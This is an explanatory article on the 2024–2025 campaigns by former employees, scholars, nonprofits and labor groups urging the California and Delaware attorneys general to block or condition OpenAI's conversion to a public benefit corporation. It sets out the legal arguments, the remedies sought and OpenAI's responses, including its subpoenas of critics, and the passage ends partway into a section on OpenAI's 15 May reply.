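# Public campaigns urging state attorneys general to block or condition OpenAI's restructuring

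## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the attorneys general's power over it

In 2025 former employees of OpenAI, AI researchers, law professors, nonprofits and labor groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block or change the restructuring of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity. In December 2024 the charity's board, which still controlled the business, published a plan to have a new for-profit corporation run it. Some campaigners wanted the charity to keep control of the technology. Others wanted the state to have the charity's assets valued and moved to independent management. In October 2025 the attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, agreed not to oppose a revised plan after OpenAI accepted conditions.

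### The charity of 2015 and the company of 2019

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, which has no stock and therefore no owners. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, quoted the nonprofit's founding certificate in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Under the certificate, the nonprofit's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. These terms apply the charitable trust principle, which requires whoever holds assets given for a charitable purpose to use them only for that purpose.

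OpenAI's stated purpose in 2015 was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. OpenAI now describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Donations paid for OpenAI's early research. OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from cloud providers. Not for Private Gain (2025), the group of former employees, scholars and advocates that wrote to both attorneys general that April, put the figure at $130.5 million. By 2019, however, OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, mostly for computing power and staff. As an example of the growth in cost, the company's lawyers wrote in a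 letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

Because a charity cannot sell shares in itself, the board created a company under the nonprofit in March 2019. The company, OpenAI LP, could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit controlled it through OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned manager entity with the power to govern the business. Investors had no say over the charity. The nonprofit also moved some of its assets into the company and, according to OpenAI's lawyers, received a stake of equal value in return, based on an independent valuation. From then on, the charity's wealth consisted mainly of its interests in the business.

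The profit cap limited what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI negotiated it with each investor and set it at 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million in that round could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. Later investors were to have lower caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not in the first round. A cap this high would not affect an ordinarily successful company. OpenAI designed it for the case in which it built AGI and, as its leaders expected, created far more value than it owed its investors.

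Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a given beneficiary or purpose. In a normal company, they owe it to the company and its shareholders, but the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who also controlled the business, owed it to the mission. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Investors accepted this in writing. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the clause of the company's operating agreement under which the duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

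The board used its power most visibly in November 2023, when it fired Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman. He soon returned to the job, and most of the board members were then replaced. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, began writing to the attorneys general after this episode.

### The plan of 27 December 2024

OpenAI's board proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with ordinary shares. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. For OpenAI, the stated benefit would be the mission.

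The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, valued by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's board expected the nonprofit to become one of the best-resourced in history.

The announcement did not explicitly say that the nonprofit would lose control, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* noted in January 2025. But as a shareholder with a grant-making program, the nonprofit would not have run the company, and Jennings's office later said the original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business.

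OpenAI gave three connected reasons for restructuring. First, it needed capital to compete with rivals whose spending donations could not match. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, according to the lawyers' letter. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at this scale, wanted conventional equity and fewer special arrangements. Second, competitors could offer researchers lucrative packages, while OpenAI's staff held an unusual, capped financial interest. Third, OpenAI objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

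Money OpenAI had already raised also depended on the change. The company closed a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), had promised investors that it would convert within two years or let them reclaim their money. Its lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made "near-term structure changes" a condition.

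These reasons support issuing ordinary shares more clearly than they support ending nonprofit control. When the lawyers set them out in that letter, OpenAI had already announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, and the lawyers argued that this version would also attract the capital OpenAI needed.

### Why two state officials mattered

American law makes the state, usually through its attorney general, responsible for going to court when a charity's directors fail in their duties. Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue, and its donors have little recourse either, as the tax law specialist Luís Calderón Gómez told Fortune (2024). The public is supposed to benefit from the charity but can seldom sue over it.

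Delaware's attorney general claimed authority over OpenAI because its nonprofit was incorporated in the state. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

California's authority over OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation, comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI, Inc. has its headquarters in California and registered with the state's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017.

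In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers declined to discuss how far Bonta's authority reached or which state's law applied, saying that OpenAI was cooperating with both offices anyway. No court had to decide either question. In October, OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its recitals place the nonprofit under the Supervision Act, and its terms include an acknowledgment that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California.

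An attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, use this authority to sue on the state's behalf. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now ran a rival company, xAI, sought that status. He had been suing OpenAI in federal court since August 2024. Bonta's office refused his request in a decision attached to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so the state's power remained with Bonta and Jennings. Campaigners without Musk's standing as a former donor had even less chance of forcing the issue in court, which made writing to the two officials the obvious course.

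### What "no objection" means

Press reports usually said the attorneys general had to approve the deal. Reuters wrote that Bonta's office "needs to approve" the transition (*California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), and Fortune wrote that the plan required approval in both states. When the reviews ended, the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, ran the headline *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025).

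Bonta and Jennings each decided not to object to the restructuring, which both states by then called a recapitalization. Neither ruled that it was lawful or granted a license that OpenAI needed to proceed. In the memorandum, Bonta's office committed that the attorney general "shall not object", but only if OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material, no material change made that information out of date, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. The office reserved all its other rights, and the memorandum does not affect either party's rights in other litigation. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, conditional on a list of commitments.

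Section 5914 of California's Corporations Code requires the attorney general's consent when a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility, such as a hospital, sells or transfers assets. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the section did not apply to OpenAI, and the memorandum contains no reference to it.

According to the memorandum, OpenAI gave notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the signing, but the memorandum cites no statute that required this notice. It separately requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before consenting to any future change of control of the PBC, change to the PBC's mission, material reduction of the nonprofit's special voting rights, or move of either headquarters out of California.

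An attorney general who objected would have had to go to court and persuade a judge, which is a weaker power than a veto. In practice, though, a lawsuit by either state could have delayed the restructuring long enough to threaten funding that investors had made conditional on finishing it in time. The officials could therefore bargain over terms that no statute required OpenAI to accept.

### The reviews and the order of events

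Both reviews began before the large campaigns of April 2025. Jennings opened hers on 9 October 2024, in response to news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. She wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that her office must be able to examine the terms of any such transaction before it was completed. Her office later hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. She made the review public in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's case, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported.

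Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask for its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an account of how it meant to transfer them, with an answer due on 8 January 2025. He described the investigation as already under way, and Bloomberg had reported talks between OpenAI and the office in November. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said in October 2025 that the investigation had taken place over "the last year and a half". Taken literally, that puts the start around April 2024, months before the first press reports of a plan to restructure, so the phrase is probably loose or includes earlier inquiries.

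The main events ran as follows.

- 30 September 2024: Public Citizen (2024) asks Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets in any conversion.
- 9 October 2024: Jennings opens Delaware's review.
- 6 December 2024: Bonta's office asks OpenAI for its plan and the value of its assets.
- 12 December 2024: Meta urges Bonta to stop the conversion, according to The Markup.
- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC.
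- 27 December 2024: The advocacy group Encode opposes the restructuring in Musk's case with Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024).
- 30 December 2024: Jennings discloses her review to the federal court.
- March 2025: The judge denies Musk's request to halt the restructuring, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted.
- 9 April 2025: EyesOnOpenAI petitions Bonta.
- 11 April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees file a brief in Musk's case, reported by Fortune (2025).
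- 14 April 2025: Bonta's office serves its refusal to let Musk sue on the state's behalf.
- Late April 2025: Not For Private Gain sends its first letter to both attorneys general.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI (2025) announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- 12 May 2025: Not For Private Gain sends a second letter, which it publishes on 15 May.
- 15 May 2025: OpenAI's lawyers answer the EyesOnOpenAI petition.
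- September 2025: OpenAI states that the nonprofit's stake in the PBC would exceed $100 billion.
- 27 October 2025: California and OpenAI conclude their memorandum of understanding.
- 28 October 2025: Jennings issues her Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the new structure to the same day.

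## The demand to keep nonprofit control: the Not For Private Gain letters and Encode

Not For Private Gain asked Bonta and Jennings to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control of the company's technology, no matter how much the nonprofit might be paid to give up that control. Twelve former OpenAI employees and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group with three full-time employees, had already made that argument in Musk's federal lawsuit. Each group offered the court an amicus brief, in which outsiders to a case give the judge information or arguments.

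### Two briefs in Musk's case

Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that sought to halt the restructuring. In Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), its lawyer Tyler Whitmer wrote that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate" under the December plan, because a PBC's directors owe the public no duty under Delaware law.

The brief also named powers that the nonprofit stood to lose. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, contains a stop-and-assist commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. Encode asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could lawfully do this for a rival. It also quoted an October 2022 text message from Altman, which said that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed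 for safety". Encode concluded that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset and that no buyer could pay enough for it. In the press release by Encode (2024), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the board was "giving up its own reason for existing".

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, but thought the public interest serious enough to offer an early trial.

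The former employees, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy, filed their brief on 11 April through Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They wrote that removing the nonprofit from control would "fundamentally violate" its mission, as reported in The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, added a declaration calling the Charter "a smoke screen" that had attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. Markov worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

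OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere". This did not answer the complaint, because the nonprofit could continue to exist without controlling the company. Gonzalez Rogers later declined to accept the employees' brief, saying that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues then before her. OpenAI's lawyers still quoted the brief in their May letter to Bonta, using its praise of the nonprofit-controlled structure as a "fundamental safeguard" to defend the 2019 changes.

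### The letter of 17 April 2025

Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general on Thursday 17 April and, according to NBC DFW, delivered the letter to OpenAI's board the following Tuesday. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reported that the letter became public the next day.

Thirty-five people and two organizations signed the published letter. Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI, and five of those (Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry) had also joined the court brief. The signatories also included Lessig, Russell and three Nobel laureates: the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Two Encode staff members, Nathan Calvin and Sunny Gandhi, signed, as did Whitmer, now on behalf of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

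Not For Private Gain distinguished building AGI from making sure that it goes well. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation commit it only to making sure that AGI goes well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same distinction in 2019: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Under the Charter, OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others make AGI go well. The letter therefore treated building AGI as a means, which OpenAI should give up whenever it conflicted with that goal.

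Nonprofit control mattered because OpenAI's pursuit of profit was likely to conflict with its mission. Its founders had feared that Google, which answered to shareholders, would build AGI first. When OpenAI began taking investors' money, it kept the nonprofit in charge so that someone with no duty to those investors would decide what to do when profit and safety diverged. The group argued that if the nonprofit gave up that power, it would give up its way of carrying out the mission.

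The legal basis was *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court. Under *Oberly*, the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's legal powers), even if directors with no personal stake approve it. Applying this test to OpenAI would have required a finding that the loss of nonprofit control threatened the mission, and neither attorney general asked a court for one.

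If control serves the mission in this way, a fair price is not enough to justify selling it. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would become a grant-maker. The group compared this to a hypothetical nonprofit responsible for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 and took up other good causes. That nonprofit could not have bought back comparable influence over the bomb. The group also cited the Hershey charitable trust, which wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. A Pennsylvania court found in 2002 that even a premium for control would have been inadequate.

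The group also doubted that the nonprofit would receive any such premium. OpenAI proposed to exchange the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares in the PBC, so the promised wealth would come from what the nonprofit already owned. OpenAI had not put a value on the control the nonprofit would give up.

The letter listed six governance safeguards that the December plan put at risk. The group updated the list on 12 May, after OpenAI revised the plan. In the table, "no by default" means a safeguard would lapse unless OpenAI wrote special terms to keep it.

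| Safeguard | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe the charitable purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| A cap limits investors' profits, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a board with an independent majority | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
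| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Ownership of AGI was separate from the profit cap. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to AGI, so the nonprofit could have offered subsidized access to it or handed it to a government body. The group expected AGI to belong to the PBC and its investors under the new plan.

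The group asked the attorneys general to demand answers to 13 questions, including why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024, and who would have recourse if the PBC acted against humanity's interests. It also asked them to stop the restructuring and preserve the safeguards. Because the safeguards had not kept OpenAI's management from trying to remove them, the group also wanted a stronger board with its own staff and budget, and the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure.

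### Competition as a reason to restructure

OpenAI's main public reason for the plan was that rivals with conventional shares could attract money and staff more easily. Not For Private Gain accepted that a strong competitive position might help the mission indirectly. But it argued that OpenAI had chosen its structure knowing it would be a competitive disadvantage, and that none of its rivals was a nonprofit with a duty to the public. To justify removing that disadvantage, OpenAI would have to show that humanity would be better off if OpenAI, rather than a competitor, built AGI. The group found this hard to believe because OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety testing, failed to give a safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and pressed departing employees into restrictive non-disparagement agreements. The plan would also remove the duty to humanity that most distinguished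 OpenAI from its competitors.

The group acknowledged in a footnote that a reader could take the same record as proof that nonprofit control did not work. It answered that the attorneys general should enforce the duty. This relies heavily on the two officials, because the nonprofit's board had been in control throughout that period.

OpenAI had also warned the White House that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake American AI by 2030. The group replied that OpenAI was not the only advanced American developer, and that as a nonprofit, OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another company or to the government.

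These replies don't fully resolve the problem, because the Charter itself states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects, and a nonprofit in full control of a company that had fallen far behind would have little influence. The two sides disagreed over whether losing ground to rivals or keeping pace with them without a controlling charity was the greater danger to the mission. The group made a stronger argument when it objected that OpenAI had not explained why ordinary shares required an end to nonprofit control.

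### The reversal of 5 May 2025

OpenAI conceded that point less than three weeks later, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would control the PBC and also become a large shareholder. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. But OpenAI confirmed that it would drop another safeguard, the profit cap, which Altman said had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate.

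Altman and Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, both wrote that OpenAI had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. In October, the Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and said that keeping the nonprofit in control had been one of Jennings's aims since her review began. Each side had a motive for this account, since OpenAI still needed the officials' goodwill and Jennings was describing her own success. Still, the officials' pressure is the best-supported cause, because the accounts agree and the officials had the power to delay a deal on which billions of dollars depended.

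The public campaign's effect is harder to establish. The reversal came 18 days after Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general, but OpenAI did not name the civic leaders it had listened to. Jennings had by then been reviewing the plan for six months, so the letter may mainly have given her office more arguments for a position it already held.

Musk's lawsuit probably contributed to the change too, although Altman apparently told reporters that it had nothing to do with it, a denial that Fortune (2025) openly disbelieved. Courthouse News reported that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of Musk's claims on 1 May but let his fraud claims proceed. Those claims concerned an alleged promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, so abandoning nonprofit control would have looked riskier that week than it had in December.

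OpenAI also had a business reason to leave the nonprofit some power. In February, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board rejected the bid. Days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, explained that such rights could help the board fend off a hostile takeover and overrule other investors. OpenAI was thus considering partial nonprofit control two months before the April letter, but this plan would have preserved only some of the board's powers after the conversion, which is less than OpenAI promised in May.

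### What "control" would mean

On 12 May, five of the campaigners wrote to the attorneys general again: Calvin; Whitmer; Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Vivian Dong of Whitmer's organization; and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who had written a book on public benefit corporations. They welcomed the update as a possible "step in the right direction". But OpenAI had published few details, so they examined how much control the nonprofit would have under Delaware law if OpenAI added no special terms.

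They first pointed out that the existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, while the directors of a public benefit corporation need only balance the two. Only significant shareholders can sue if the directors neglect the public benefit. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case in which a shareholder had sued on those grounds since Delaware created this type of company more than a decade earlier.

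Before the restructuring, the nonprofit governed the business directly. Voting control would not fully replace that authority, because a controlling shareholder does not manage the company. It elects directors, can sometimes remove them, and approves or rejects fundamental transactions that they propose.

If the nonprofit's board could no longer direct the business, the attorneys general would lose power too, because they could no longer influence the business through the board. They had no direct authority over a PBC's decision to put profit first, unless it involved criminal activity.

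The campaigners illustrated the problem with a director whom the nonprofit elects. Such a director might, for example, have to decide whether to delay a profitable product for further safety tests. The director must weigh profit, the public benefit and the effects on other people, just as a director elected by investors must, and might conclude that this duty requires an immediate release. The nonprofit could fire the director and elect another, but the replacement would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice, even at the risk of also being fired.

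A duty to balance also allows directors to choose the delay, and they have a reason to do so if the nonprofit can remove them. The power to hire and fire directors would therefore give the nonprofit considerable influence over the PBC, but it would not give the mission the absolute priority it had under the operating agreement.

The group asked the attorneys general to require its first remedy and either of the other two:

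- **Remedy 1:** The PBC's certificate of incorporation should state that directors and officers owe their primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that all other interests come second.
- **Remedy 2(a):** A contract should give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, above all the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors. OpenAI should not be able to dilute these powers later.
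- **Remedy 2(b):** Alternatively, the certificate should set up some other system of enforcement, at least as independent and strong as the attorneys general's existing oversight.

The first remedy would create the duty, and the others would ensure that someone could enforce it. In this letter, the group set aside the profit cap and the ownership of AGI, though it warned that abandoning them could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors.

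OpenAI's lawyers supplied some of the missing details three days later, in their reply to Bonta about the EyesOnOpenAI petition. They said the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent. These powers would partly satisfy remedy 2(a), although the lawyers did not mention a power to fire executives.

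OpenAI's lawyers did not offer remedy 1. OpenAI told Bonta that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests", as in any Delaware PBC. Not For Private Gain objected to this rule, but the lawyers presented it as an advantage because it would make the company accountable to investors and other stakeholders. Both sides read Delaware law the same way, but they disagreed about whether the nonprofit's power over the directors made up for the directors' divided duty.

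### The transparency letter and the subpoenas

By August the campaigners still did not know what the final terms would be. Not For Private Gain, EyesOnOpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston, put seven questions to OpenAI in an open letter. More than 100 people and organizations signed, including nine former OpenAI staff members and former board member Helen Toner, according to Encode (2025). They asked whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put the mission first, whether the nonprofit would lose power, and whether its directors had financial conflicts of interest. They also asked about the profit cap, the Charter, the commercial use of AGI, and the operating agreement, which OpenAI had never published in full. Outsiders needed that agreement to compare the nonprofit's new powers with its old ones, as remedy 2(a) required.

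That same month, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and Calvin, its general counsel. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Johnston and the Midas Project. It issued the subpoenas as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit, but Calvin accused the company of using the case as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them".

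In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company had subpoenaed Encode because it had sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported Calvin's reply that Musk did not fund Encode. Kwon defended the other subpoenas similarly, saying the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston replied that neither he nor his organization had been involved in the lawsuit.

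Kwon published the nine document requests sent to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduced them. Several fit his explanation because they concern Musk's possible role in founding or funding Encode, or in organizing the August letter. Others go well beyond it. One covers all documents about OpenAI's governance and any potential change to it, with no mention of Musk. Another covers everything about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode had worked on and that the legislature was still debating when the subpoena arrived. Kwon defended the word "all" as standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down. But a request for every document on the restructuring included documents about the campaign before the attorneys general, and Johnston said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, former employee and congressional office his group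 had spoken to.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics. He wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never responded. By the time Kwon wrote, the period for gathering evidence had closed, and he said most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered.

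## The demand to protect the charity's assets: EyesOnOpenAI and OpenAI's reply

Not For Private Gain held that no payment could make up for the loss of nonprofit control. EyesOnOpenAI would accept OpenAI's becoming an ordinary company if the charity's assets were properly accounted for, the charity received full value for what it gave up, and an organization independent of OpenAI held and managed the proceeds. In KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, said the coalition was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit".

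The San Francisco Foundation and the nonprofit LatinoProsperity led the coalition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Its members included other foundations, civic groups such as TechEquity and Color of Change, and labor groups such as the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council and United Domestic Workers.

### Public Citizen's earlier request

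Public Citizen had asked Bonta for much the same thing in 2024. Its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, sent on 30 September, estimated the value of the nonprofit's control. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, wrote that control normally commands a premium of 20 to 30% of a company's value. OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion, so even the lower rate gave $30 billion. Weissman thought the true figure was higher, because the new owners could run OpenAI for profit and the nonprofit could not. He also wanted separate compensation for the loss of the profit cap. The 20 to 30% range is a rule of thumb from ordinary takeovers and is not based on OpenAI's finances.

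Public Citizen sought more than money. It proposed an expert board, funded by OpenAI, that would report to Bonta and decide when the company had built AGI. The technology might then pass to the State of California. At a minimum, OpenAI would have to license it free of charge to the state and federal governments.

In December 2024 Public Citizen wrote to both attorneys general about who should receive the payment. Its letter, *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, argued that the nonprofit could not bargain fairly with its own subsidiary. Altman would be on both sides, as a director of the nonprofit and chief executive of the company, and the board appeared to have promised investors that it would give up control before anyone had settled the price. Public Citizen therefore wanted the nonprofit dissolved and the money paid to a new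 charity.

### The letter of January and the petition of April 2025

EyesOnOpenAI's members first wrote to Bonta on 29 January 2025. The first page of their letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), is misdated 2024, but the later pages have the right date and the letter discusses the plan of December 2024. The coalition asked Bonta to investigate and seek a court order against the restructuring. It said OpenAI should be able to proceed only with an independent valuation of the charity's assets and governance free from profit-seeking incentives.

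The model for the demand was a series of health-care conversions. In January 1993 the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. The attorney general and the state's health-plan regulator pressured Blue Cross, which agreed to fund two new foundations with stock and cash worth over $3 billion. The insurer Health Net also had to endow a foundation when it became a for-profit company. Two of the resulting foundations, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, signed both the January letter and the April petition.

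The coalition developed its legal case in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* of 9 April, arguing that everything the nonprofit had built by 2019, including its research, software and staff as well as its donations, belonged to a charitable trust. That year OpenAI moved most of these assets into a for-profit company. The coalition accepted that this was technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board kept control. It argued that the board's failure to remove Altman in November 2023 showed that this control no longer worked, and that the December plan would formally end it.

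The petition also objected to a 2020 change in the nonprofit's stated purpose, which removed a commitment to seek to open-source its technology (release it for anyone to use and modify). The coalition argued that OpenAI had made the change to suit Microsoft, which had recently invested. It cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case in which a California appeals court ruled that a corporation formed to run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead. Under that ruling, it is not enough for the new use to be charitable or desirable.

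In its tax argument, the coalition said that investors were the charity's real beneficiaries. Federal tax law, like the nonprofit's founding certificate, bars a charity's earnings from benefiting private parties. Citing press and analysts' accounts, the coalition wrote that Microsoft was entitled to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and then to 49%, with 2% going to the nonprofit, until Microsoft reached a cap of about $92 billion.

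It asked Bonta to conduct an investigation with forensic accounting and then to sue for an order that would:

- halt the restructuring until OpenAI had resolved the concerns about assets, control and purpose;
- require a full accounting of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed;
- value the assets at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount of Musk's bid, and include the value of the right to control OpenAI;
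- transfer all the charitable assets to new or existing charities with no ties to OpenAI.

The coalition's publicity included a much larger figure. *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, a press release the San Francisco Foundation issued the same day, put the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion." In the petition, $300 billion is the valuation of the whole company, including the parts that belonged to investors and employees, so it is a poor estimate of what the charity owned.

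The coalition's legal argument is also in some tension with its remedy. If *Queen of Angels* ties assets to the specific purpose for which a charity received them, the money could not go to just any good cause in California. The petition allowed for this by requiring recipients to be able to advance the nonprofit's own purposes. But a charity that owned no AI company would have found it harder to influence how AGI is built, and Not For Private Gain rejected any sale of control for this reason.

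### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity also petitioned in April, according to *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The coalition had already sponsored a California bill, AB 501, that could have blocked the restructuring. The bill's author, Assemblymember Diane Papan, replaced its contents with provisions on aircraft liens, and her office told KQED that the original subject needed more time and study.

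OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the group. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wrote to the group's president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, to ask who funded it, noting that its public positions echoed Musk's. The group was too new to have had to disclose its funding in tax documents, according to *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links* (2025). OpenAI later filed a complaint with California's Fair Political Practices Commission that accused the group of breaking lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*, which cited Politico. These are allegations by an interested party, and similar language is weak evidence of common funding.

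### OpenAI's reply of 15 May

O'Leary and William Savitt, another of OpenAI's lawyers, answered the EyesOnOpenAI petition ten days after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Several of their points depended on that announcement.

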